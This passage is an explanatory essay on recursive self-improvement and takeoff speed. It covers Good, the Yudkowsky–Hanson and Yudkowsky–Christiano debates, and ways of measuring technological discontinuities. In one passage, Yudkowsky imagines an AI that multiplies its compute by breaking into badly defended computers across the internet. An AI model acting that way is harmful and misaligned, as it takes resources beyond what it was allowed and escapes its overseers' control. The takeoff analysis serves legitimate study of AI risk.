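# Would an AI that understood its own source code cause a sudden jump in the speed of AI research?

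## What is the claim, and what would count as a discontinuity?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. People have argued since the 1960s about whether this would raise AI's abilities steadily, rapidly, or hardly at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, argued in a series of blog essays in late 2008 that the rapid rise would come when an AI understood the design that makes it intelligent.

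The British mathematician Irving John Good described a precursor of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

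Good's very short argument leaves open how quickly the improvements would come and how large they would be. A machine that can design a better machine might need ten years to do it, or the improvement might be tiny and the next one even smaller. Good also started from a machine that already outdoes every human at everything, so he didn't need to ask what a less capable machine would have to understand before it could start designing better ones.

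### The 2008 claim

In "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", posted on 24 November 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that AIs would experience discontinuities in their growth on "becoming able to do AI theory itself". Eight days later, in "Hard Takeoff", he was more specific. He expected "a discontinuity at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory", in the way that human researchers try to do it. In his view, the AI would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard university textbook, and not just its own source code. Only then could it take over all the work that had produced it, including what human researchers had done, and feed its gains back into that work.

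Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" to mean a rise to far beyond human ability within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He was more tentative about the rest of the claim. He guessed that an AI would become capable of AI theory at about the time it could handle whatever humans can handle, but he called the intuition behind this guess untrustworthy. He allowed that the AI might reach that point through a series of smaller self-improvements that began much earlier. He also doubted that any mathematics could predict the path, so he made only a qualitative forecast, and anyone who wants to check it has to supply the measurements.

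### Access, editing and theory

"Insight into its own source code" can mean three different things, and an AI could have one without the others.

"Understanding its own source code" can mean that an AI can read the programs that define it. Any system with a copy of its own files has this access, whether or not it can make sense of them. The phrase can also mean that the AI can change those programs and run the result. A compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions, can do this in a modest way. If it is good at speeding up programs, it can process its own code and become faster, but this works only once, and a second pass makes it no faster.

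Or it can mean a theory of why the design works that is good enough to predict which changes will improve it. From here on, "insight" means a theory of this kind, which is close to how Yudkowsky uses the word. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he described an insight as a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems", and gave Newton's calculus as an example. He also told a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic piecemeal. They first gain the ability to add 5, later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and learning to add no longer gives them any advantage. A creature that understood addition would have gained all the cases at once.

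A small calculation shows what a theory is worth. Suppose that one edit in a hundred helps, and that it takes a day to test an edit. An AI that picks its edits blindly finds an improvement about every hundred days. Give it a theory good enough that one pick in five works, and it finds an improvement about every five days. That is twenty times the pace, with exactly the same access and the same power to edit as before. (The day spent on each test is now the bottleneck, meaning the input or task that holds back the whole process however fast the rest becomes.)

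The textbook requirement shows that the 2008 claim is about theory. An AI textbook contains general principles and almost no code from any particular system, and anyone who could improve on those principles could design an AI quite unlike themselves. So the words "its own" matter less to the claim than they first seem to. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, uses "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that improves its own files and for an AI that builds an entirely new system. The phrase is still ambiguous, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" in it is.

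### What a present-day AI system consists of

Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a system built from the start to understand and rewrite its own design. Present-day systems are developed differently.

Engineers write the source code, the human-readable programs that define, train and run the system. One of these programs defines a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random, and so the network produces nonsense. A training program then gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later rounds the training program rewards the network for answers that a computer can check, mostly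 in mathematics and coding, and Salvaggio credits this step with much of the recent improvement in both. When training ends, most of what the system can do is stored in the weights, and hardly any of it is in the source code.

Engineers build a scaffold, also called a harness, around the trained network. It is ordinary software that sends the network its instructions, gives it tools such as a web browser, and stores its notes. Developers need computing power, called compute, to train models, run them and carry out experiments.

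In one respect, Good's description fits this picture better than the phrase "source code" does. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and his own theory to explain only part of its behaviour.

AI systems already help to build several of these parts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware architectures and generate synthetic (AI-generated) training data. But the edits take effect at different speeds. A change to the scaffold works the next time the system starts, while a change to the training code doesn't alter existing weights and has no effect until someone trains a network with it, which can take months for a leading model. The generation time is the time it takes for an AI's research to produce an improved AI. A hard takeoff within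 weeks would need either a very short generation time or very large gains from the parts that an AI can change without a new round of training.

### Level and speed

A change can only be called discontinuous relative to an earlier trend. AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, developed a way to measure discontinuities in the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how a researcher chooses something to measure, estimates its past rate of progress, and calculates how many years of progress at that rate the newest figure represents. Subtracting the years that actually passed gives the size of the discontinuity. For example, suppose a quantity was 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and is now 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took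 only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group noted discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large.

An imaginary index of AI capability that has been rising by 15 points a year could jump in two ways. It could gain 45 points overnight and then keep rising by 15 a year, which would be a jump in level worth three years of progress. Or its rate of increase could double overnight to 30 points a year, which would be a jump in research speed, the rate at which AI capability improves.

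| Time after the event | Old trend | Jump of 45 points, then the old rate | Rate doubles to 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | 100 | 145 | 100 |
| One month | 101.25 | 146.25 | 102.5 |
| One year | 115 | 160 | 130 |
| Three years | 145 | 190 | 190 |
| Five years | 175 | 220 | 250 |

Anybody watching would see the jump in level the next morning. The jump in speed is just as sudden, but it appears in the level only as a bend. After a month it has added a point and a quarter, which could easily be noise, and it takes three years to bring the index to where the jump in level put it at once. After that it stays ahead. A sudden change in research speed therefore matters more in the long run, but is much harder to notice when it happens.

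AI Impacts' version of the counting method suits jumps in level better than jumps in speed. If readings are yearly and the rate of progress doubles, the next reading shows two years of progress in one, which is a discontinuity of only one year. The reading after that shows the same. AI Impacts starts a new trend once faster growth has lasted for two readings, so the faster rate then becomes the norm and the discontinuity disappears from the count. Applying the same test to the speed itself fixes this. If research speed had been rising by one point a year and then went from 15 to 30 within a month, the jump would equal fifteen years of the earlier rise in speed.

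Past technologies include examples of both sudden jumps and changes of speed. In its survey of them, AI Impacts (2015) reports that argon flashes, an extremely bright artificial light source, produced about a thousand years of progress in light intensity at once. Book production after the printing press is more like a change of speed, since its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. The survey also counts discontinuities of more than a hundred years in the book figures, but some of them may be due to the spacing of the data, with readings fifty or a hundred years apart. At the new rate, production doubles 2.3 times in a century, which would have taken about 242 years at the old rate. A reading once a century would therefore show a discontinuity of about 142 years even if output had never jumped. Whether a change looks sudden depends on how often someone measures it, and an AI index with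 one reading a year could not show whether a takeoff took three weeks or ten months.

The ten-year threshold is too strict for AI. On the imaginary index, a jump would have to reach 150 points above the trend to meet it. That is sensible for technologies with long records, such as cotton gins and ships, but AI research moves quickly, and three years of progress in a week should also count as a discontinuity. For judging Yudkowsky's claim, a discontinuity is a change that is large relative to the earlier trend and happens in far less time than the trend would have needed.

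### Acceleration and explosion

Acceleration is any rise in research speed, whether sudden or gradual, so someone can reject a discontinuity and still expect fast change. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has argued for a continuous takeoff, expects a great deal of acceleration. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his view that AI will be another, faster step in an existing pattern of growth, "a further increase in rate but not a discontinuity", and labels such trends "continuous, but fast".

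An intelligence explosion is acceleration that sustains itself because each improvement makes the next one larger or makes it come sooner. It doesn't have to begin with a jump. Suppose each year's AI systems are better researchers than the last, and this raises research speed by 10% every year, from 15 points a year to 16.5, then to 18.15. The speed doubles in a little over seven years and keeps climbing, without a jump in any year.

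A jump also does not have to lead to an explosion. A lucky discovery about training might add 45 points in a week and nothing afterwards. AI tools might double the pace of human researchers within a month, and the pace might then stay at that level permanently. This kind of gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much faster people or organisations do research with AI than without it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include a loop that only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, or one whose gains soon fade, so recursive self-improvement in this sense does not guarantee an explosion.

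Yudkowsky forecasts a change that is both sudden and self-sustaining, and he attributes both features to the AI's grasp of AI theory. Evidence about one part of this forecast may not bear on the others. According to Salvaggio, the evaluation organisation METR published a report in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously did in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to help from AI. If that is right, AI has sped up AI research at one company. But a figure for a whole year doesn't show whether the improvement came in a single month or steadily across all twelve, or whether the faster research was speeding up the next round.

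## Why might understanding its own design make an AI speed up suddenly?

Over thousands of years, people have made some discoveries, such as writing and the scientific method, that made later discoveries easier. But nobody has used a discovery to redesign the human brain, and the engineers who built the first computers had much the same brains as the people who planted the first crops. Yudkowsky's argument is about what would happen if an AI could use its discoveries to redesign itself.

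### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky pictured progress in layers. The bottom layer is knowledge, which includes tools and methods as well as facts. Above it is the mind that produces and uses the knowledge. The top layer is the process that built the mind, which for humans was natural selection. Natural selection shaped the brain over millions of years, but the knowledge the brain produces has never changed that process. Someone who learns calculus can solve more physics problems, but still has the same neurons firing at the same speed.

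AI research is the process that builds an AI's mind, and it consists of knowledge and skilled work, which a mind can produce. So an AI that can do AI research can contribute to the process that built it. It uses what it learns about how minds work to build a better mind, which then learns more. In 2008 Yudkowsky called this closing the loop, and he thought it was the biggest single reason to expect a hard takeoff.

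Engineers could start this loop with a seed AI that wasn't superhuman, as long as it could make the next improvement and carry on from there. The idea comes from a period when Yudkowsky expected people to design a mind deliberately, part by part. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. In other early work he divided general intelligence into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. If an AI had an architecture like that, it could learn a lot about how it thinks by reading its own source code.

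Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the seed could be far less capable than the machine Good started from. Natural selection has no foresight and can't write code, yet it produced human beings after going through perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. At the other extreme, he considered an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster than any human and exploring many ideas in parallel. He reasoned that if that AI couldn't build something better than itself, humans couldn't either. He guessed that the threshold lay somewhere between an improved compiler and this sped-up von Neumann, and admitted that the guess rested mostly on ignorance.

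### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky explained the loop by comparing two ways of holding a bond. Someone who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total received after t years is y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. This is a straight line on a graph. Someone who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, so y grows faster as it gets larger. The equation is dy/dt = my, where dy/dt is the rate at which y changes and m is now the rate of return. Starting from one unit, the solution is y = e^(mt), which is exponential growth. With £1,000 at 10% a year, the spender has collected £3,000 after thirty years and still owns the original £1,000, while the reinvestor has about £17,400.

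People already use knowledge to produce more knowledge, though, and world output has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. An AI that only did the same would be one more contributor to that growth. Yudkowsky expects a steeper curve because the AI would also improve its own ability to contribute, as if part of each year's interest went towards raising the interest rate.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to show that progress should accelerate when researchers benefit from their own results. He supposed that computers double in speed every 18 months while human engineers do the research, and then imagined the researchers running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months however many doublings there are. He didn't believe speeds would become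 infinite after three years, since physical limits would stop them, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

Growth can accelerate smoothly, without a sudden jump. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses the first nuclear reactor to explain how a loop could produce a sudden change. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The growth of the reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out a little at a time, and after each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. He then ordered a last pull of twelve inches and correctly predicted that the radiation would keep rising.

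The final k was 1.0006. At 0.9994, one splitting atom sets off a chain of about 1,700 on average, and then the chain dies out. At 1.0006, the expected chain has no end. The two values differ by about a tenth of one percent. Someone who knew only that earlier pulls had done nothing dramatic would have had no reason to expect the last one to be different.

The reactor also shows that a self-sustaining loop can be slow. Fermi's pile doubled its output every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late, when fission products break down. According to Yudkowsky, a pile that reached the same k using only the neutrons released immediately would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. For AI, the generation time is how long one improvement takes to lead to the next. The hard takeoff he described requires an AI that can find large gains using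 computers it already has or can rent at short notice, without waiting for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky noted that the comparison is inexact, because uranium atoms repeat the same event, whereas an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. Many self-improvement loops also have a k far below one. Even a compiler that used its extra speed to search for further savings in its own code would soon stall. In Yudkowsky's example, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24%, and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 25%.

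### Why insight should differ from search

The argument therefore needs a reason why k would rise when an AI comes to understand AI theory. Yudkowsky's reason is that understanding changes how much effort it takes to find improvements, and he illustrated this with chess.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, looked ahead through an enormous number of possible move sequences. If every position offers thirty moves, looking one move further takes thirty times as much work, so computing power has to multiply for playing strength to rise by a fixed step. A commenter on the blog, Michael Vassar, had observed that human players seem to gain rank in proportion to the hours they study, and he found the contrast bizarre. Yudkowsky thought it natural, because Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves while Kasparov searched its regularities, such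 as the sorts of position that tend to win, and each regularity covers millions of positions.

Better understanding has improved computer chess. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which had a chess rating of about 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points higher should score about 95% of the points in a match, and Deep Rybka gained that advantage with a fifth of the computing power. But the programmers had the insight, and their program still relied on search. Deep Blue also won its 1997 match against Kasparov, so enough search can beat a great deal of insight.

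Intelligence may not have regularities of this kind. One reader asked Yudkowsky for evidence that insight applies to "understanding and creating intelligences", and pointed out that the recursion has no power without such insight. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a designer of minds may face thousands of interacting details with no equivalent of calculus to cover them all. Calculus is also an awkward example, because it didn't lead to a second calculus twice as powerful. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* concedes that although great insights in history have often led to other insights, nobody can repeat the same one.

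The level of ability at which the jump would come is also uncertain. Yudkowsky thought an AI might contribute almost nothing until it could do real computer science, because weaker systems would be like mice trying to improve mice by changing them more or less at random. If so, human researchers would do nearly all the work until then, and the AI would make a sharp difference once it could do AI theory. If weaker systems can already do much of the improving, part of the gain comes earlier and the jump is smaller. The 2008 forecast of a discontinuity at AI theory is most plausible in the first case. Yudkowsky's median estimate for the start of an explosion was well below the level of the fast von Neumann.

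### Chimpanzees and idle computers

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect sudden gains, and he gave them very different weights.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees to suggest that general intelligence might have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is fitted. The two species have similar genes and brain anatomy, but only humans have built spacecraft. He called this a light suggestion, since many improvements could have added up over several million years. He had preferred that kind of explanation in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where he wrote that our ancestors "fell up the stairs" under steady evolutionary pressure, as one change made the next more useful, perhaps from modelling other minds to language to politics.

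By 2013 Yudkowsky was using the same history to support a claim he trusted more, that intelligence hadn't become steadily harder to improve. He noted that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* but only 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. He also thought that if better brain circuitry had soon stopped bringing useful gains, evolution would have kept ability at the old level and shrunk the brain to save energy, but brains grew larger instead.

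The weakness of this evidence is that people accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees don't. If language was a one-time gain that let millions of people build on each other's work, then the gap between what chimpanzees and humans have achieved is a poor guide to what the next improvement to a brain would bring. Yudkowsky replied that humans may be only barely able to build on each other's work, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another as AIs might. That's a fair point, but it shows only that there is room for improvement. He also acknowledged that the fossil record can't show whether improvements became easier or selection for intelligence became stronger. The evidence also comes from only one species.

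Yudkowsky said he suspected that a medium-sized computer cluster with the right program could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person, because neurons fire about a hundred times a second and the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. If so, discovering the right program would put years of accumulated computing power to use all at once. A reader objected that the brain makes up for slow neurons by running enormous numbers of them in parallel, but Yudkowsky thought that most of this parallel work was a clumsy substitute for speed.

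Computing power could also arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the changes it already has in mind. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power by renting computers or breaking into badly defended ones across the internet. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement is also worth more because it applies to more machines. Yudkowsky compares this with a million-dollar innovation that makes a firm's processes 1% better, which is a great investment for a firm worth a billion dollars but a terrible one for a firm worth ten million. More hardware could therefore push k from below one to above it without any new insight.

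He saw very little way to quantify that possibility. The possibility also depends on the AI starting small. A developer that already trains its models on the largest clusters it can obtain doesn't have a ten-thousandfold increase available.

### Must it fizzle or explode?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that a self-improving AI's improvements would almost certainly either soon stop producing further improvements or set off runaway progress. Anything in between would require improvements to become harder at exactly the rate at which the AI became better at finding them, and he saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a repost of his essay for a reading group, describes the likelihood of anything resembling human-scale progress as "unbelievably low".

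Self-improvement would fizzle out if improvement grew only with the logarithm of effort, so that ten times the work brought one more unit of improvement. A thousand units of work would then bring three units of improvement. Adding those three to the original thousand would raise the improvement only to 3.0013, and further rounds would add almost nothing. Yudkowsky takes this position seriously because many search problems in computer science behave this way, and he answers it mainly with evidence from human evolution.

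In the comments, a reader made the best objection to the claim. Yudkowsky had modeled reinvestment with the equation dy/dt = my, where m can take any value. At 2% a year the quantity doubles every 35 years, and at 200% a year it doubles every four months. The equation sets no boundary between slow and fast growth. The value of m depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes. The table below shows how long a thousandfold increase takes for some fairly ordinary values of both.

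| Growth in each round | Rounds of one week | Rounds of one month | Rounds of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 6 years | 36 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 17 months | 8.5 years |
| 100% | 10 weeks | 10 months | 5 years |

The improvement sustains itself in all of these cases, but only doubling every week comes close to a hard takeoff. Such a process can take ten months or six years without a finely tuned law of diminishing returns.

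One of Yudkowsky's two answers was that a process that could take anything from a second to a billion years has no special reason to take a length of time that people would find manageable. But that range spans about sixteen and a half powers of ten, and a month to a century covers three of them, or nearly a fifth, which is far from unbelievably low. The process also isn't a random draw. As another commenter pointed out, human researchers would do all the early work, and the AI would go on depending on the human economy for parts, so its pace would be tied to the human timescale from the start.

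The other, better answer is that the rate m shouldn't stay constant, because the AI is improving the thing that sets it. Yudkowsky accepts that there must be a border region in which an AI improves itself slowly and steadily, but he expects any AI there to be moving towards the fast part of the curve, so slow self-improvement would be temporary. This argument doesn't establish how long that phase would last, and by 2013 he no longer claimed to know. He wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years", or days or seconds. Since he allows that it could take years, the claim that a process must either die out or keep growing holds up reasonably well, but it doesn't imply that the growth must be sudden.

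### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers published a paper on the intelligence explosion in 2010 and a reply to responses in 2012. In the reply, which Yudkowsky quotes, he said the key issue was a "proportionality thesis": among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. An argument for an intelligence explosion that uses this thesis needs the following steps.

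1. People can build an AI that is more intelligent than they are by some amount δ.
2. If a designer is more intelligent by δ, the best system it can design is also more intelligent by δ.
3. Each AI in the series builds the best successor it can, and nothing prevents it.
4. Therefore the series goes on rising for as long as the second step holds.

Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 on some imaginary scale and can build an AI of 110. By the second premise, that AI can build one of 120, which can build one of 130. If ten extra points in the designer add only five to the AI it builds, the series runs 110, 115, 117.5 and never passes 120. If they add fifteen, it runs 110, 125, 147.5, and each step is larger than the last. The return on each added point plays the same part as k in the reactor, and the series grows without limit only if that return is at least one.

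The thesis alone does not imply an intelligence explosion. With a return of exactly one, the series rises by ten each generation, which at one generation a year is steady progress without acceleration. To get an explosion, we must also assume either that the return is greater than one or that more intelligent designers finish their work sooner.

Understanding its own design would not by itself make an AI speed up suddenly. Yudkowsky's discontinuity also requires the return to be low while the AI lacks a theory of why its design works, and to rise sharply once it has one. His 2008 forecast depends mostly on this extra premise, which the contrast between Deep Blue and Kasparov illustrates but does not prove.

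### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong about where improvement comes from. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about this in late 2008.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to stay hidden until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked readers what would convince them to invest. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history were large enough to change the world's rate of growth.

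He then described a real attempt by Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, better than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on the right kind of self-improvement. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that a few key insights aren't enough to make a tool effective, because it also needs "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

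Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps a programmer with some tasks, but it doesn't design the next mouse or change the programmer's brain. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky argued, the outcome would have been different. In comments that he and Hanson reprinted, he said the loop lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term. He said many inventions widen the range of things people can improve, and asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive.

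The underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred to extrapolate from growth that economists could measure. Yudkowsky borrowed his answer from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s a well-known relation between inflation and unemployment broke down after the US central bank changed its policy, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, we shouldn't expect a growth curve recorded while all researchers had human brains to hold once researchers can redesign their own brains. This is a good reason to distrust the old curve, but we can't use it to predict the new one.

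Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected a large and fairly sudden rise in speed. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson treated the arrival of farming and industry as past jumps in the growth rate and expected another. He thought it would take a few years at most, and that afterwards the world economy would double every week to every month. He expected the whole economy to share the speedup, while Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a single project would pull far ahead.

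Small insights don't rule out a fast takeoff either. If each one improves an AI by half a percent, about 140 of them double its performance. A community that finds 140 a year doubles performance every year, with no single discovery that looks like a discontinuity. An AI that could find 140 in a day would double it in a day, which would look very sudden. Hanson's objection therefore holds only if small insights require many separate people and a lot of practical use, and an AI can't replace either. Thousands of copies of one AI might serve as a community of builders, but they would be a poorer substitute for users, who discover a tool's flaws by trying to do their own work with it.

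Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to be too different to exchange improvements, which would let a leader keep its advantage. Then chess programmers began to publish their source code, and chess programs improved faster because everyone could copy everyone else's ideas. This, together with Hanson's argument that successful AI techniques would drive out the wide variety of early designs, later moved Yudkowsky "significantly" towards taking seriously a takeoff that many AI systems share, although he still thought a local one more likely.

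## Would weaker self-improvement come first and smooth out the jump?

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems will come to do AI research and that this will lead to runaway growth, but he disagrees about what happens beforehand. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will usually build that version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will therefore come before one that is great at it, and will already have sped up research by the time the great one appears. The great one will then add less than it would have added to the work of unaided people.

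Christiano also argued that if a company could raise a large sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would probably have been enough to train a less capable AI that could still transform the world. That AI would have earned enormous profits over those six months, so he thought it almost certain that someone would have found it worth building.

Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His view is usually called "slow takeoff", which is misleading because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times today's rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, he gives a fast takeoff a chance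 of about one in three.

### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online chat that September. Yudkowsky first went through it passage by passage, and then the two argued.

Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions come first, but denied that their effects are only a little smaller. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI might share nearly all of its successor's design but lack the one part that makes the successor powerful. He added that human history is a poor guide to self-improvement, because people have no access to their own source code or documentation for it, and can't copy themselves and experiment on the copies.

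He sketched one way this could go. A company uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, including the design of smaller AIs. The company then has the next version work on its own design, and the result is much better at building AIs. The staff are excited and give it ten times the computing power. Each version is a modest advance on the last, but nobody outside the company has seen any of them.

Christiano's best reply to the comparison with chimpanzees was that natural selection wasn't selecting them for science or technology, so a small change to their brains could bring a huge gain that nothing had yet exploited. He argued that AI developers want useful intelligence and will take such gains as soon as they can. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight,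 but only because the chief executive had ignored the obvious need for one for years. Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming at general intelligence. He still thought human evolution proved that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once.

It does prove that, but for such a change to cause a jump in AI, developers must also have overlooked it while spending heavily on the search. Yudkowsky thought this happens all the time, because large fields contain areas where hardly anyone is working. His example was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Other companies were spending billions on better software, but no comparable team was building a system like it. Christiano answered that a trend breaks like this when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual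 programmers, and that the break amounted to only a few years of progress. Self-improvement is no longer neglected in this way. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a policy essay from early 2026, reports that every leading American laboratory has a public goal of creating AI agents that build their own successors. That favours Christiano, although a laboratory could still find a neglected method of reaching the goal.

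### Mediocre first, but for how long?

Yudkowsky used the reactor analogy again to argue against the claim that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one. He wrote that simple models of self-improvement don't behave smoothly, because there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

A reaction with k just above one diverges slowly from one with k just below it. After a hundred generations, a reaction with k at 0.999 has shrunk by about 10%, and one with k at 1.001 has grown by about 10%. If each generation of AI research took a month, those hundred generations would take more than eight years. Crossing the threshold produces a sudden rise only if k goes well past one or the generations are very short.

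Yudkowsky's own model includes a visible stage of mediocre self-improvement before the threshold. Below the threshold, each stray neutron that enters a pile sets off a chain averaging 1/(1 − k) splittings, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In the analogy, the stray neutrons are discoveries by human researchers, each of which leads AI systems to further discoveries. The AI would multiply what people achieve by two, then by ten, then by a hundred, long before it could keep going without them.

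The model doesn't determine how long that stage lasts, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's better argument. He noted that an almost critical pile did exist before Fermi's pile went critical, but only about an hour before. Humans took some ten thousand years to go from improving their own thinking in a mediocre way to being barely able to build AI, and ten thousand years is a very short time for evolution. He suggested that a mediocre self-improving AI might likewise come a month, or an hour, before a great one.

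Christiano thought the human researchers set the timescale, because AI will overtake them when it is improving things about as fast as they are. He thought this could happen when AI took a year to double its abilities, long before it could double them in ten seconds. He therefore expected that once AI's output matched that of humans, it would take roughly a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. After AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

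If the intervals keep halving like that, every later doubling fits into a single year. Christiano's smooth path therefore ends almost as abruptly as Yudkowsky's, and the practical difference is a year or two of visible warning. Christiano has been right so far about the order of events. Hyperdimensional reports that the large American laboratories have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering, and no great self-improver appeared within a month of the first useful coding tools. Yudkowsky could answer that coding tools don't count as self-improvement, or that k is still far below one.

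### Looking for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano suggested Codex, a new AI model for writing code. He guessed that it might soon be worth something under $10 million a year and that its value would then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but" Christiano's smooth curve. They couldn't settle on a measure. Yudkowsky worried that competition would keep earnings low however useful the tools became, and Christiano pointed out that neither of them would be surprised if Codex came to nothing.

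They also considered a year of 10% growth in world output. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true, but that it was also consistent with his own view. He expected regulation to keep most AI products out of the economy, so that output would stay on trend until AI ended the world. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky then couldn't win the bet before the world ended. They hadn't agreed on anything by the time Christiano went to bed.

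Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had caught people like Christiano off guard without stating in advance what he himself expected. The complaint was fair, because a forecast of ordinary progress followed by a sudden end gives observers almost nothing to check beforehand. But Yudkowsky's doubts about output as a measure were also reasonable. If an AI can design a vaccine in an hour but approval still takes a year, output won't reflect the improvement. It also won't reflect a sudden rise in research speed inside a laboratory. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky said that would be a cool thing to measure, but he wasn't convinced it mattered.

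### How often technologies have jumped

Both men argued from examples, and each could always find more. AI Impacts tried counting jumps instead. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrive at once, and calls it robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new figure to lie clearly outside it.

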